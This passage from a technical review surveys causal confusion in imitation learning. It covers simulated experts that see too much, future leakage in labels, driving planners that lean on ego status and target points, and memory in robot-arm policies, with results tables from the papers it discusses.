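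Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study what happens when the model gets feedback and can try again. Suppose there are five options. The expert picks the right one 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. After each choice, a signal indicates whether the choice was right, but the signal is wrong 20% of the time.

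Suppose the model picks option A at random and the signal is negative. An expert would have picked A with probability 0.9 if A were right and 0.025 if B were right, a ratio of 36. A negative signal has probability 0.2 if A is right and 0.8 if B is right, a ratio of 1/4. A clone that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the two ratios, so each failure makes A nine times more probable relative to B, and the clone keeps picking A. The correct formula counts only the signal, so each failure would cut A's probability relative to B to a quarter of its previous value.

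If the signal were wrong only 1% of the time, the product would be 36/99, or about 0.36, and the clone would move on to another option. Swamy and colleagues found the same kind of sudden switch in simulations with five options, where a small change in either error rate decided whether cloning worked. When it failed, the clone was still repeating its first guess after 2,000 steps and was right in one episode out of five. Cloning worked in more settings when the expert made more mistakes. That fits Spencer and colleagues' ratio C, since a less reliable expert visits more of the situations the learner will reach.

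This repetition looks like the copycat problem, but here it comes from a missing input. Swamy and colleagues prove that training on the learner's own behaviour can avoid it, as in DAgger, which needs an expert to answer queries, and GAIL, which needs only an environment to practise in. Over a long episode, these methods' average shortfall from the expert depends only on the error that remains late in the episode. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, and for some problems the actual shortfall is about that large.

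Swamy and colleagues conclude that interaction is necessary and sufficient to prevent the repetition. It is necessary only in the worst case, since cloning succeeded in some of their simulations. For interaction to be sufficient, the history must eventually reveal the hidden cause, and the learner must be able to recover from its early mistakes. A tail light that changes every few seconds and leaves no trace in the cars' positions does not meet the first condition.

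They also trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, to copy an expert that was given a target speed. The learner observed only whether it was above or below that speed. Giving a cloned policy the last five time steps lowered its reward, while DAgger's reward did not fall sharply. The same happened with the four-legged Ant, which learned its target speed only after 200 steps.

### Noise that the expert cannot see either

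Some hidden influences are unknown even to the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats these separately from influences that only the expert knows. For example, suppose a driver's intended steering command is −0.5 times the car's offset from the lane centre. A gust pushes the car to the right and also turns the wheels slightly to the right. The recordings then contain large offsets paired with commands that correct too little.

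If the offset has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with the gust's effect on the wheels, ordinary regression gives a coefficient of −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the clone would correct only a fifth of each offset.

An instrumental variable can remove this bias. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so higher prices appear to increase sales. Fuel costs affect sales only through the ticket price, so the price changes they cause can be used to estimate how price affects sales.

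Shao and colleagues use the earlier part of the recording as the instrument. In the wind example, that could be the car's offset a few seconds ago, which helps to predict the current offset but has nothing to do with the current gust. If its covariance is 0.4 with the current offset and −0.2 with the current command, the estimate is −0.2/0.4 = −0.5, the driver's true rule. In general, the method looks for a policy π such that

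E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ the history up to now and hₜ₋ₖ the history up to k steps ago. The algorithm first trains a model to predict the recent history and the action from the older history. It then trains the policy on samples from that model.

The method needs no expert queries, and it beat earlier causal imitation methods in a simulated ticket-pricing task and on simulated robots. It assumes that the noise adds to the action and that noise k steps apart is independent. Engineers have to know k or an upper limit for it, and a larger k weakens the instrument. The policy can also use the history to infer things that only the expert saw, but it cannot infer an unrecorded tail light that leaves no trace there.

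### Simulated experts that know too much

Driving researchers create the missing-input problem themselves when they use a simulated expert. In CARLA, they often write an expert program that reads the exact state of the simulation, then train a camera-based student to copy it. The expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The student receives an image of an apparently clear road labeled "brake", and can only treat the label as noise or associate it with something visible, such as the van.

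Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, call this visibility asymmetry. They also describe uncertainty asymmetry, in which the expert has access to every other car's exact speed, so it can safely leave gaps that would be dangerous for a student relying on sensors.

To fix this, Nguyen and colleagues took information away from the expert. It now ignores road users that the student's cameras can't see, given the weather and time of day, and stops only for traffic lights within the cameras' view. It brakes when a visible hazard is near, even if it doesn't predict a collision. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across their path. The researchers trained the same student on equal amounts of data from the old and new experts. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

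| Expert that produced the data | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| Restricted | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |

The expert's score did not change, so the student improved because the demonstrations became easier to copy. The gain was much larger on Longest6 v2, where routes are about 2 km long, than on the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive. The researchers made both changes together, so the experiment does not separate the effect of hiding objects from that of more cautious driving.

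Even with a restricted expert, a camera is not as good as direct access to the simulation. *Ego2Flow* (2026) measures how automated cars affect traffic as a whole. LEAD scored highest of the three end-to-end models, but rule-based drivers that read the simulator's state had higher totals.

### Labels that contain the future

A training label can also depend on something nobody knew at the time. Many driving models learn to predict a path over the next few seconds, and the label is the path the expert then drove. In the earlier example, the car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, filmed at ten frames a second. If the path covers two seconds, the labels for the last 20 of the 300 frames show the car moving off, although the light in those images is still red.

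Chang, Kim and colleagues call this future leakage in *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their model sometimes switched between braking and accelerating while the light was red. To fix this, they search the recordings for moments when the relevant light turns green, or when a stopped car changes from steady braking to acceleration. They then rewrite the labels just before each one so that the path stays in place and the action is full braking.

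Chang and colleagues tested relabelling in ten simulated scenarios, running each three times. The average driving score rose from 72.99 to 87.18, and every scenario improved. The three scenarios that tested compliance with traffic lights gained 12 to 13 points each, but the roundabout gained 25, so better behaviour at red lights may not have been the main reason for the improvement.

### Lights too small to read

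A traffic light in the picture can still be effectively missing, because it may cover only a few pixels. Weng and Yun (2026), studying driving networks that can switch between image resolutions, shrank a CARLA model's input images to three quarters of their width and height. The model ran more red lights but did not leave its lane significantly more often, since lane markings are much larger.

They then let the model use small images on most of the route and full-size ones near traffic lights. Compared with using small images throughout, this cut red-light violations from 42 to 15 in one timing condition and from 43 to 17 in another. Switching required knowing where the lights were, information a real car could get from a map. Other teams add a camera. According to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), several leading CARLA models use a zoomed view to detect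 distant lights.

More processing can't restore detail missing from the encoded image. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) describes a vision-language model built to focus on small objects in traffic. When asked about a distant signal at night, the model wrongly answered "green" because the encoded image no longer held reliable information about the signal's colour.

Giving a model the state of the light directly avoids this problem. In *DriveZero* (2026), adding that state as an input improved a driving policy's score in all six test settings. An extra reward for obeying red lights then cut red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six scores fell because the benchmark does not count these violations. In *RedLight-VLA* (2026), training a model to recognise the signal state as a side task made it overshoot red lights less often but stop at green ones more often.

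Even recorded traffic light states are not always reliable. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) filled in missing states and corrected wrong ones in a widely used dataset of real traffic. The researchers had no record of the true states, so they checked their corrections against the cars' movements, assuming that few drivers run red lights.

### Other cars as a stand-in for the signal

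That check works because moving cars reveal the state of the light, which also makes them a shortcut the model can learn. A car that covers many pixels is easier to detect than a small lamp. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues studied Learning by Cheating, a camera-based CARLA model. They saw it stop at a red light and then set off when the opposing traffic moved, although its own light was still red. It also ran red lights or failed to restart, and these problems seemed to occur mainly when no other cars were around.

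Biswas and colleagues blurred one region of the image at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. In one scene where the car failed to restart, the most influential region was the base of the traffic light, which looks the same whether the light is red or green.

These are observations of individual runs, without a count of how often other cars triggered the mistake. A controlled test would keep the light red and change only the traffic. *SAM* (2019) reports that on roads with no other traffic, Codevilla and colleagues' CILRS crossed traffic lights on green only 42% of the time. A model that had also learned the reasons for stopping did so 87% of the time. CILRS therefore used the lights poorly, but the result does not show that it depended on other cars, because there is no matching figure for busy roads.

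In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of driving policy, one cloned and one trained by reinforcement learning, on 10,000 scenes from real traffic. When they removed every other vehicle, both policies left the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road should be easier. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues had excluded scenes with traffic lights, so the policies were not using the other cars to infer the signal. They may have been using the cars to tell where the road went, or may have seen too few empty roads in training.

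### What gaze supervision changes

A driver's eyes usually rest on whatever matters for the next decision, so a record of gaze can show a model where to look. Biswas and colleagues recorded about 70 minutes of driving by seven people in a virtual-reality version of CARLA. From each image they made one copy with the gazed-at regions blurred and another with everything else blurred. If φ(x) is the network's internal representation of the original image, the added loss is

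max(‖φ(x) − φ(x with the rest blurred)‖² − ‖φ(x) − φ(x with gazed-at regions blurred)‖² + α, 0)

where α is a fixed margin. The loss falls when blurring what the driver looked at changes the representation more than blurring the rest. The car needs no eye tracker once training is over.

The next table gives the Longest6 driving score, out of 100, and the overlap between the regions that influenced the model and the regions people looked at.

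| Further training of the model | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Original and human driving, no gaze | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Original and human driving, with gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Human driving only, gaze loss alone | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Program's driving, with artificial gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

Adding gaze to the same data raised the driving score by 1.8 points, but the model still drove badly. The highest overlap with human gaze came with the lowest driving score. The best score came from artificial gaze, which a program generated from the exact positions of objects in the simulator, and which did not change the overlap. Overlap with human gaze is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has learned to drive.

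*GABRIL* instead trains the network so that its strongest internal activity falls where the person looked. On ten CARLA tasks chosen as likely to cause causal confusion, it improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. The comparison used only one trained model per method. GABRIL's developers say it was not designed for the copycat problem, which is temporal rather than spatial. Gaze also can't supply information the camera didn't capture.

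### When to add an input and when to remove one

Adding an input helps if the expert acted on it, it affects whether the action was right, and the model can read it reliably both in training and on the road. The state of a traffic light meets these conditions. If the car cannot have the input, the next best choice is to restrict the expert to what the car can sense.

Removing an input helps if the remaining inputs still contain the reasons for the action and the input's connection with the right action no longer holds once the model is driving. The previous action in de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar task is one such input. Removing an input can also help if it ties the model's actions to a hidden influence on the outcome, as the left car's braking did in Zhang and colleagues' test.

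Neither change is enough when the car can't sense the reason for an action, or when one input is both a reason and a shortcut. A driver at a junction has to watch other cars to avoid hitting them, so a model needs them as input, but their movements also indicate whether the light is red or green. The model then needs examples where the light can't be inferred from the traffic, such as a red light with traffic moving and a green light on an empty road. For a hidden cause that lasts the whole drive, it needs training that includes the results of its own mistakes.

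## Driving planners that use their own speed and route points instead of the cameras

A car's own speed is another input that a planner can use both legitimately and as a shortcut. The planner needs it to predict how far the car will travel in the next few seconds. But in a recording, the speed also reflects what the human driver had already decided to do, which caused the inertia problem in CARLA. A planner that relies on this shortcut can still get excellent scores in tests on recorded drives, because it never has to get a stopped car moving again.

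### A planner with no cameras

Researchers often score planners open-loop on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded 20-second driving scenes. Twice a second, the planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The path error is the distance in metres between the car's predicted and actual positions, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The collision rate is the share of predicted paths that would hit another road user in the recording.

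*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner called AD-MLP that receives no images. Its input is 21 numbers that give the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. A small network with two hidden layers turns these into a path.

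With only past positions and headings as input, AD-MLP had a path error of 0.97 m. Adding acceleration cut the error to 0.49 m, then adding velocity cut it to 0.35 m, and adding the command cut it to 0.29 m. The camera-based planners VAD and UniAD had errors of 0.37 m and 1.03 m. VAD had a lower collision rate than AD-MLP (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819.

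The command reveals part of the path that the planner has to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds. The collision rate is also flawed, because the usual test draws other road users on a grid of half-metre squares, which makes about 2% of the human driver's paths count as collisions although the driver hit nothing. The researchers call their model an "impractical toy" and present it as a criticism of the benchmark.

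### Camera-based planners against four kinds of number

AD-MLP's use of past positions was open to objection because a human driver had produced them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed them in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle (the direction the car points in) and command.

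Li and colleagues compared it with versions of UniAD and VAD that differed in where ego status entered. Both planners turn the camera images into a bird's-eye map of features, then plan a path from it. Even in the official versions, the scene encoder, which builds the map, used ego status, which earlier comparisons had overlooked. Li and colleagues also used a finer grid, counted a path as a collision if it hit anything at any point, and added a measure of how often a predicted path crosses the edge of the road. Their collision rates are therefore not comparable with AD-MLP's.

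| Planner | Where ego status enters | Path error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Scene encoder | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD | Scene encoder and planner | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Scene encoder | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD | Scene encoder and planner | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
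| Ego-MLP | Only input, with the command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | Only input | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The camera-based planners matched Ego-MLP on path error and collisions only when they received ego status in both places. Continuing straight at the current speed gave a smaller path error than either planner without ego status. The cameras helped most with staying on the road, where Ego-MLP did worse than every version of UniAD.

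Li and colleagues report that straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes and 87% of the evaluation samples. On such data, learning more about the road can lower a planner's overall score. When they trained their own simple camera-based planner to recognise road markings and edges as well, its path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m and its collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. However, it crossed the road edge less often (2.60% of the time instead of 4.26%), and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. The overall collision rate doesn't show this improvement because turns are only 13% of the samples.

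### Why open-loop scores reward the shortcut

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s. A planner that estimates the speed from images and is wrong by 10% will misplace the car by 1, 2 and 3 m after one, two and three seconds, an average error of 2 m. A planner that has the exact speed but ignores a gentle acceleration of 0.5 m/s² will be off by 0.25, 1 and 2.25 m, or about 1.2 m on average. A planner that has both the speed and the acceleration makes almost no error, whether the car holds its speed or accelerates gently. The speed and acceleration readings from the car's own sensors therefore determine most of the score.

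Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes at 4 m/s². In the frame just before braking starts, a planner that predicts a constant 10 m/s will be off by 2, 8 and 17.5 m after 1, 2 and 3 seconds, or about 9.2 m on average. If one frame in a thousand is like this, it adds less than a centimetre to the overall path error. Half a second later, the recorded acceleration shows the braking, and the planner can extend it without any information about the pedestrian.

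The same is true in every later frame, because the recorded speed already reflects the driver's reactions to the scene. Guan and colleagues conclude that such distance-based scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

### A weak benchmark or weak planners?

Ego-MLP's scores show that the benchmark is weak, since a planner can do well on it without perceiving anything. We can't conclude from them that UniAD or VAD ignore their cameras, because few of these scenes would reveal the benefit of careful perception.

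To test the planners themselves, Li and colleagues changed the inputs of a trained VAD that received ego status in both places.

| Change to the input | Path error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Snow added to images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| All images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

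With ego status and blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects or road markings, yet its path error rose by only 9 cm. The same test on a VAD without ego status raised the path error from 1.25 to 4.33 m and the collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. So VAD can plan from its cameras, but mostly stops doing so when it also receives its own speed. In another planner, built by Li and colleagues, adding ego status made training converge very quickly, and the strongest features in the bird's-eye map moved from the road ahead to the area around and behind the car. This looks like gradient starvation, with speed as the stronger feature.

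With blank images, however, VAD's collision rate over the full three seconds rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to 62 of the 5,119 samples. VAD was therefore using its cameras in a few of the cases where they mattered.

The speed tests are harder to interpret. Even a planner with perfect vision would plan a shorter path if its speedometer showed half the true speed, unless it could work out the speed from the images. A large error under a false speed shows that the planner relies on the speed reading, but some reliance is appropriate. The test also exposes a flaw in the road-edge measure, because a planner given a speed of zero plans almost no movement and so rarely leaves the road.

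*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) uses these results to argue for directly measuring which parts of a scene a planner relies on. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) similarly perturb the inputs of a CARLA planner and call for richer, less biased data.

A planner that doesn't use the cameras is easier to detect when the test driving is more varied. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on a wider range of behaviour than nuScenes contains. AD-MLP, the one without camera input, had the largest path error and also drove worst in closed-loop simulation, where it completed 1% of its routes successfully. An open-loop score can therefore partly reflect driving ability if the recorded situations are difficult enough.

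### Driving from memories of other days

NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, aims to stop planners from scoring well without using the cameras. It excludes scenes in which constant speed is a good enough plan, and it replaces path error with a score from a four-second simulation that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The planner still sets its whole path at the start, from the recorded speed and images. A planner given only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, far below the best camera-based planners.

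Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) show in *Driving on Memory* that part of the loophole remains. They took DrivoR, a planner that scores 93.7 with cameras, and replaced its current images with what the cameras recorded within 20 metres of the same position on up to ten earlier drives. These recordings contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the place tends to be, but nothing about the cars, pedestrians or signals present now. All versions in the table receive ego status, and higher scores are better.

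| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, road users added | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM, closed-loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On the first version of NAVSIM, seeing the current traffic raised the score by only 2.6 points. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which the planner with memories stopped at a red light or crosswalk it could not observe. In most of them, the recorded ego status showed that the driver had already begun to brake, and the planner's memory of a crosswalk ahead was a cue to keep braking. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic is often dense, which avoids many collisions within four seconds and sacrifices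 only some progress. The second version of NAVSIM adds reactive traffic and a second stage that starts from simulated positions, but each stage still starts with a sensible speed and heading.

RealEngine allows a closer comparison because its open-loop and basic closed-loop tests use the same NAVSIM scenes over the same short horizon. The planner with memories matched the one with cameras in the open-loop test but scored 16 points lower in the closed-loop test, where the human driver's speed is available only at the first step. On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, so even the first speed reading is uninformative.

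But closed-loop testing alone is not enough. The planner with memories performed almost as well as the camera version on HUGSIM, whose scenarios come from only 12 mostly straight routes. Löwens and colleagues therefore recommend adding road users that force the planner to react. RealEngine includes such road users, but in only 21 tests.

These results are about benchmarks, and the high score of the planner with memories doesn't mean that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras. The planner with memories had extra training to drive that way. In the tests with added road users, DrivoR scored almost twice as high with cameras as with memories, so the cameras were giving it useful information.

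### Separating the scene from the speed

The simplest remedy is to withhold ego status from the planner, but this makes ordinary driving worse. In *DiffE2E* (2025), removing it lowered a CARLA planner's closed-loop driving score from a little over 80 to 68.9.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, keep the input but restrict where it goes. They blame the design of planners like VAD, in which ego status enters the scene encoder and mixes with the image features before any planning starts. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches:

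1. The scene branch builds its bird's-eye map without ego status, detects road users and lane markings, and forms a plan from them.
2. The ego branch builds a second map with ego status and forms another plan, without the detection tasks.
3. A fusion module compares the two plans and combines them, starting from a summary of the scene branch's map.

This separation blurs moving objects, because the scene encoder no longer has the car's motion, which such encoders normally use to line up successive images. Tang and colleagues therefore train the scene branch's map to resemble the ego branch's map, mainly around other road users. This could let some information about the car's speed back into the scene branch, but they argue that the amount is negligible.

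In its own tests on nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had a path error of 0.47 m and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 m and 0.28% for VAD. Adding just the two branches to the baseline cut the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15% but raised the path error from 0.57 to 0.62 m, and only the later additions brought the error down. The whole system runs at 3.0 frames a second, down from 3.4.

Tang and colleagues then repeated the false-speed test on three benchmarks.

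| Test | VAD, true speed | VAD, speed set to zero | AdaptiveAD, true speed | AdaptiveAD, speed set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes path error | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 0.47 m | 4.08 m |
| NAVSIM score | 81.2 | 51.5 | 86.4 | 61.4 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 44.35 | 14.63 | 49.47 | 19.91 |

The AdaptiveAD paper concludes that its planner depends much less on ego status. AdaptiveAD outperforms VAD in every comparison, but the evidence for reduced dependence is weaker. Zeroing the speed multiplied the path error by about nine for both planners. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, both lost just under 30 points. AdaptiveAD kept 40% of its score there, against 33% for VAD, and it lost fewer points than VAD on NAVSIM. Since any planner should react to its speed to some extent, blanking the cameras would test more directly whether AdaptiveAD now relies mainly on its scene branch.

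### Training on the planner's own speed

Engineers can also change what the speed means during training instead of changing the network. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark made from more than 1,500 hours of real driving. Its planners receive lists of lanes, signals and road users instead of camera images.

They trained a small network in a simulator in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements. The network controls its own car and earns a reward at every step for staying close to the human driver:

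reward = 0.7 · exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 · exp(−|Δv| / 4)

Here δ is the distance between the car and the human driver's position at that moment, κ is how far the human driver moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed in m/s. A small constant added to κ prevents division by zero when the human driver is stationary. The car's speed now results from the network's own actions, so it no longer indicates what the human driver decided.

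| Planner and training | Without ego status | With ego status |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, cloned | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, cloned | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Small network, trained in closed loop | 78.79 | 90.38 |

Ego status lowered the scores of both cloned planners, though only slightly for the small network, and raised the score of the planner trained in closed loop by more than 11 points. Canevaro and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that closed-loop training teaches the network how speed actually affects the next action. The result also fits the statistical view of Spencer and colleagues, since the only change needed was to train on situations the network itself produces.

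The training took 100 million simulated steps, about 30 hours on four graphics processors. In the standard test set with replayed traffic, the planner scored 86.38, while the best cloned planners reached almost 90. When the traffic reacted to the car, it scored 87.06, compared with 82.93 for the cloned planners. But it drove less smoothly than a leading cloned planner in most of the tests. Training camera-based planners the same way would require a simulator that produces realistic images at every step.

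### Steering for the next point on the route

A planner also needs to know where to go. Many CARLA planners receive a target point, which is a position in the centre of the correct lane. These points are about 30 metres apart on average. Older planners received only a command such as "turn right at the next junction". In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why the newer planners rarely drifted off their routes, even though they had learned by cloning and had no training in recovery.

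The experiment compared two versions of TransFuser, a planner that combines a camera with laser ranging, that differed in how they received the route. The version that received commands was also trained on some extra images from a shifted and rotated camera, with steering labels that lead back to the lane. Each version was trained three times, and each trained planner was tested three times on 16 routes in two towns that were not used in training.

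| Route given as | Shifted images | Driving score | Route completed | Departures from route per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12% | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4% | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7% | 0.00 |

With target points, the car never took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from its lane. To find out why, Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lanes, a situation missing from the training data. The planners with target points aimed their paths at the nearest one. The expert in the recordings drives through every target point, so heading for the nearest one fits the data well.

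If the car has drifted one metre to the right and the next target point is ten metres straight ahead in the lane centre, steering towards the point brings the car back at an angle of about six degrees. This correction happens at every target point, so the error doesn't build up. But if the road runs straight for 15 metres and then turns left at a right angle, with the target point 15 metres beyond the corner, a direct line to the point cuts the corner by more than ten metres. The bend is a conflict case, because following the road requires different steering from heading straight for the point. Jaeger and colleagues found this corner-cutting in TransFuser and another planner, TCP, both of which drove into the opposing lane at night.

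TransFuser's map of the junction was quite accurate, but the planned path did not follow it. The researchers suspected the step between the two, which averaged the features over the whole map and so discarded their positions. The target point was then the most precise position left to the planner. The researchers replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which lets the planner use features from particular places. Collisions with fixed objects, which in CARLA stand only outside the lanes, fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and adding shifted images to the training data cut them further to 0.10. The driving score rose from 39 to 43 and then 49, with spreads of six to nine points.

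These changes, together with a separate prediction of speed, longer training and more data, became TransFuser++. It scored 70 on the same routes and completed 99% of them. Each frame takes 50 milliseconds to process instead of 44. It still hit other vehicles 0.63 times per kilometre, compared with 0.35 for TCP. The planner also still depends on accurate target points. CARLA places them exactly in the lane, but a real car's map and positioning may not.

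### What the shortcut was doing for the car

Nguyen and colleagues later built on TransFuser++ and found that it still relied too heavily on the target point. When the point lay in a neighbouring lane, the car steered hard towards it regardless of traffic or obstacles. When the point lay behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the model's path prediction failed. These failures occurred even in clear weather and light traffic, so poor perception was unlikely to be the cause.

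They blamed two features of the design. First, the target point entered the network late, in a small module that adjusted the path after the larger decoder had processed the scene. Second, a single point gives little information about a manoeuvre with several steps, such as changing lanes before a turn, so heading straight for it was the easiest rule to learn. They removed the small module and gave the decoder the target point alongside the scene features, then also supplied the previous and following points.

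| Design | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Target point enters late | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Target point enters with the scene | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

Most kinds of infraction became rarer, but the car left its route more often because it no longer turned sharply back towards the next route point after an error. Cloning teaches recovery from errors poorly, and the shortcut had been compensating for this, so weakening the shortcut brought back part of the problem. To teach recovery directly, Nguyen and colleagues suggest closed-loop training, with either DAgger or rewards.

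## Robot arms that are given a memory

Past observations, like a car's speed, are an input that a model may both need and misuse. A robot arm that searches a set of drawers for a key has to remember which ones it has opened, because a closed drawer looks the same before and after the search. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BPP* that most of the best robot models still receive only the current observation or a few recent ones, because adding more history has often made them worse. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) lists three ways to add a memory: feed past observations straight into the model, store them and retrieve the relevant ones, or compress them into a running summary.

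Current robot models differ from the networks in the original copycat experiments. Most predict a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the model predicts another. Many are diffusion models, which start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several steps. A diffusion model can therefore produce any one of several plausible movements, whereas a regression model gives a single best guess.

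### Copying too much or too little

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether these newer models still copy. Like Wen and colleagues, they measured how well a small network could predict each action from earlier ones alone, and they expressed the result as a ratio:

ratio = (error in predicting the demonstrator) / (error in predicting the model)

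A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the demonstrator did. On three simulated tasks, regression models scored above 1, as in the older experiments. Diffusion models scored far below 1, which Torne and colleagues interpret as a failure to connect future actions with past ones. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, because a robot that moves erratically would also score low, whatever its network had learned from the past.

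Their remedy, past-token prediction, gives the network an extra task. From the last 16 observations, it has to output the actions the demonstrator took at those moments as well as the actions to take next. The adversarial remedy for copying did the opposite, penalising a network for retaining the previous action.

Long image histories take a lot of computation to process, so Torne and colleagues split the training into stages. They train the image encoder on short histories, freeze it, store its output for every recorded frame, and then train the rest of the network on long histories of stored features. When the robot runs, the model can also propose several chunks of actions at once, and the robot executes the one whose reconstructed past actions best match the ones it took. Going from one proposal to five raised success by about 5% on three hard tasks.

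The table gives success rates on six simulated tasks. The models without history received two frames.

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | Regression, no history | Regression, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% | 64% | 31% |
| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% | 19% | 78% |
| Tool Hang | 51% | 0% | 75% | 14% | 40% |
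| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% | 48% | 51% |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 28% | 20% | 98% | 43% | 100% |
| Long-horizon Square | 12% | 3% | 93% | 0% | 89% |

The last two tasks can't be solved without memory. In long-horizon ALOHA, for example, an arm has to pick up a block, move it to the centre and return it to where it was.

History made the diffusion models worse on all six tasks, but with past-token prediction they did better on five of them than they had without history. The regression models improved with history on five of the six, even though they were the ones that copied too much. Copying and harm should therefore be measured separately, as the results from simulated walking robots had already suggested.

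On four tasks with real robot arms, diffusion models without history succeeded 15% of the time on average, while those with history and past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time. Models with history alone almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. They failed at grasping and placing, whereas models without history tended to choose the wrong object or lose count.

### Keeping count of button presses

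Sobol Mark and colleagues built three simulated tasks that require memory. In one, a robot enters the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change every time. Remembering the last digit isn't enough, because the digit after a 1 can be 1, 2 or 3. In another, the robot puts exactly two lemons into a bowl, where they become invisible, and then presses a button. The third uses four-digit passwords that change with each attempt.

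A diffusion model that received several past frames did better than expected from earlier work, but much worse than an "oracle" model that was given the true count. It avoided complete failure partly because its image encoder was trained on the whole history. With a frozen encoder trained only on current images, the password score fell from 55.5% to 43.5%. The models in the table above all had frozen encoders, which may account for some of their poor results with plain history.

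Long action chunks also helped. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained one model to predict 10 actions at a time and another to predict 50. They trained a classifier on each model's internal features to identify how many buttons had been pressed so far. Both classifiers were accurate on new expert demonstrations. On the robot's own runs, the classifier's error rose by a factor of 7.2 for the short-chunk model and 2.9 for the long-chunk model.

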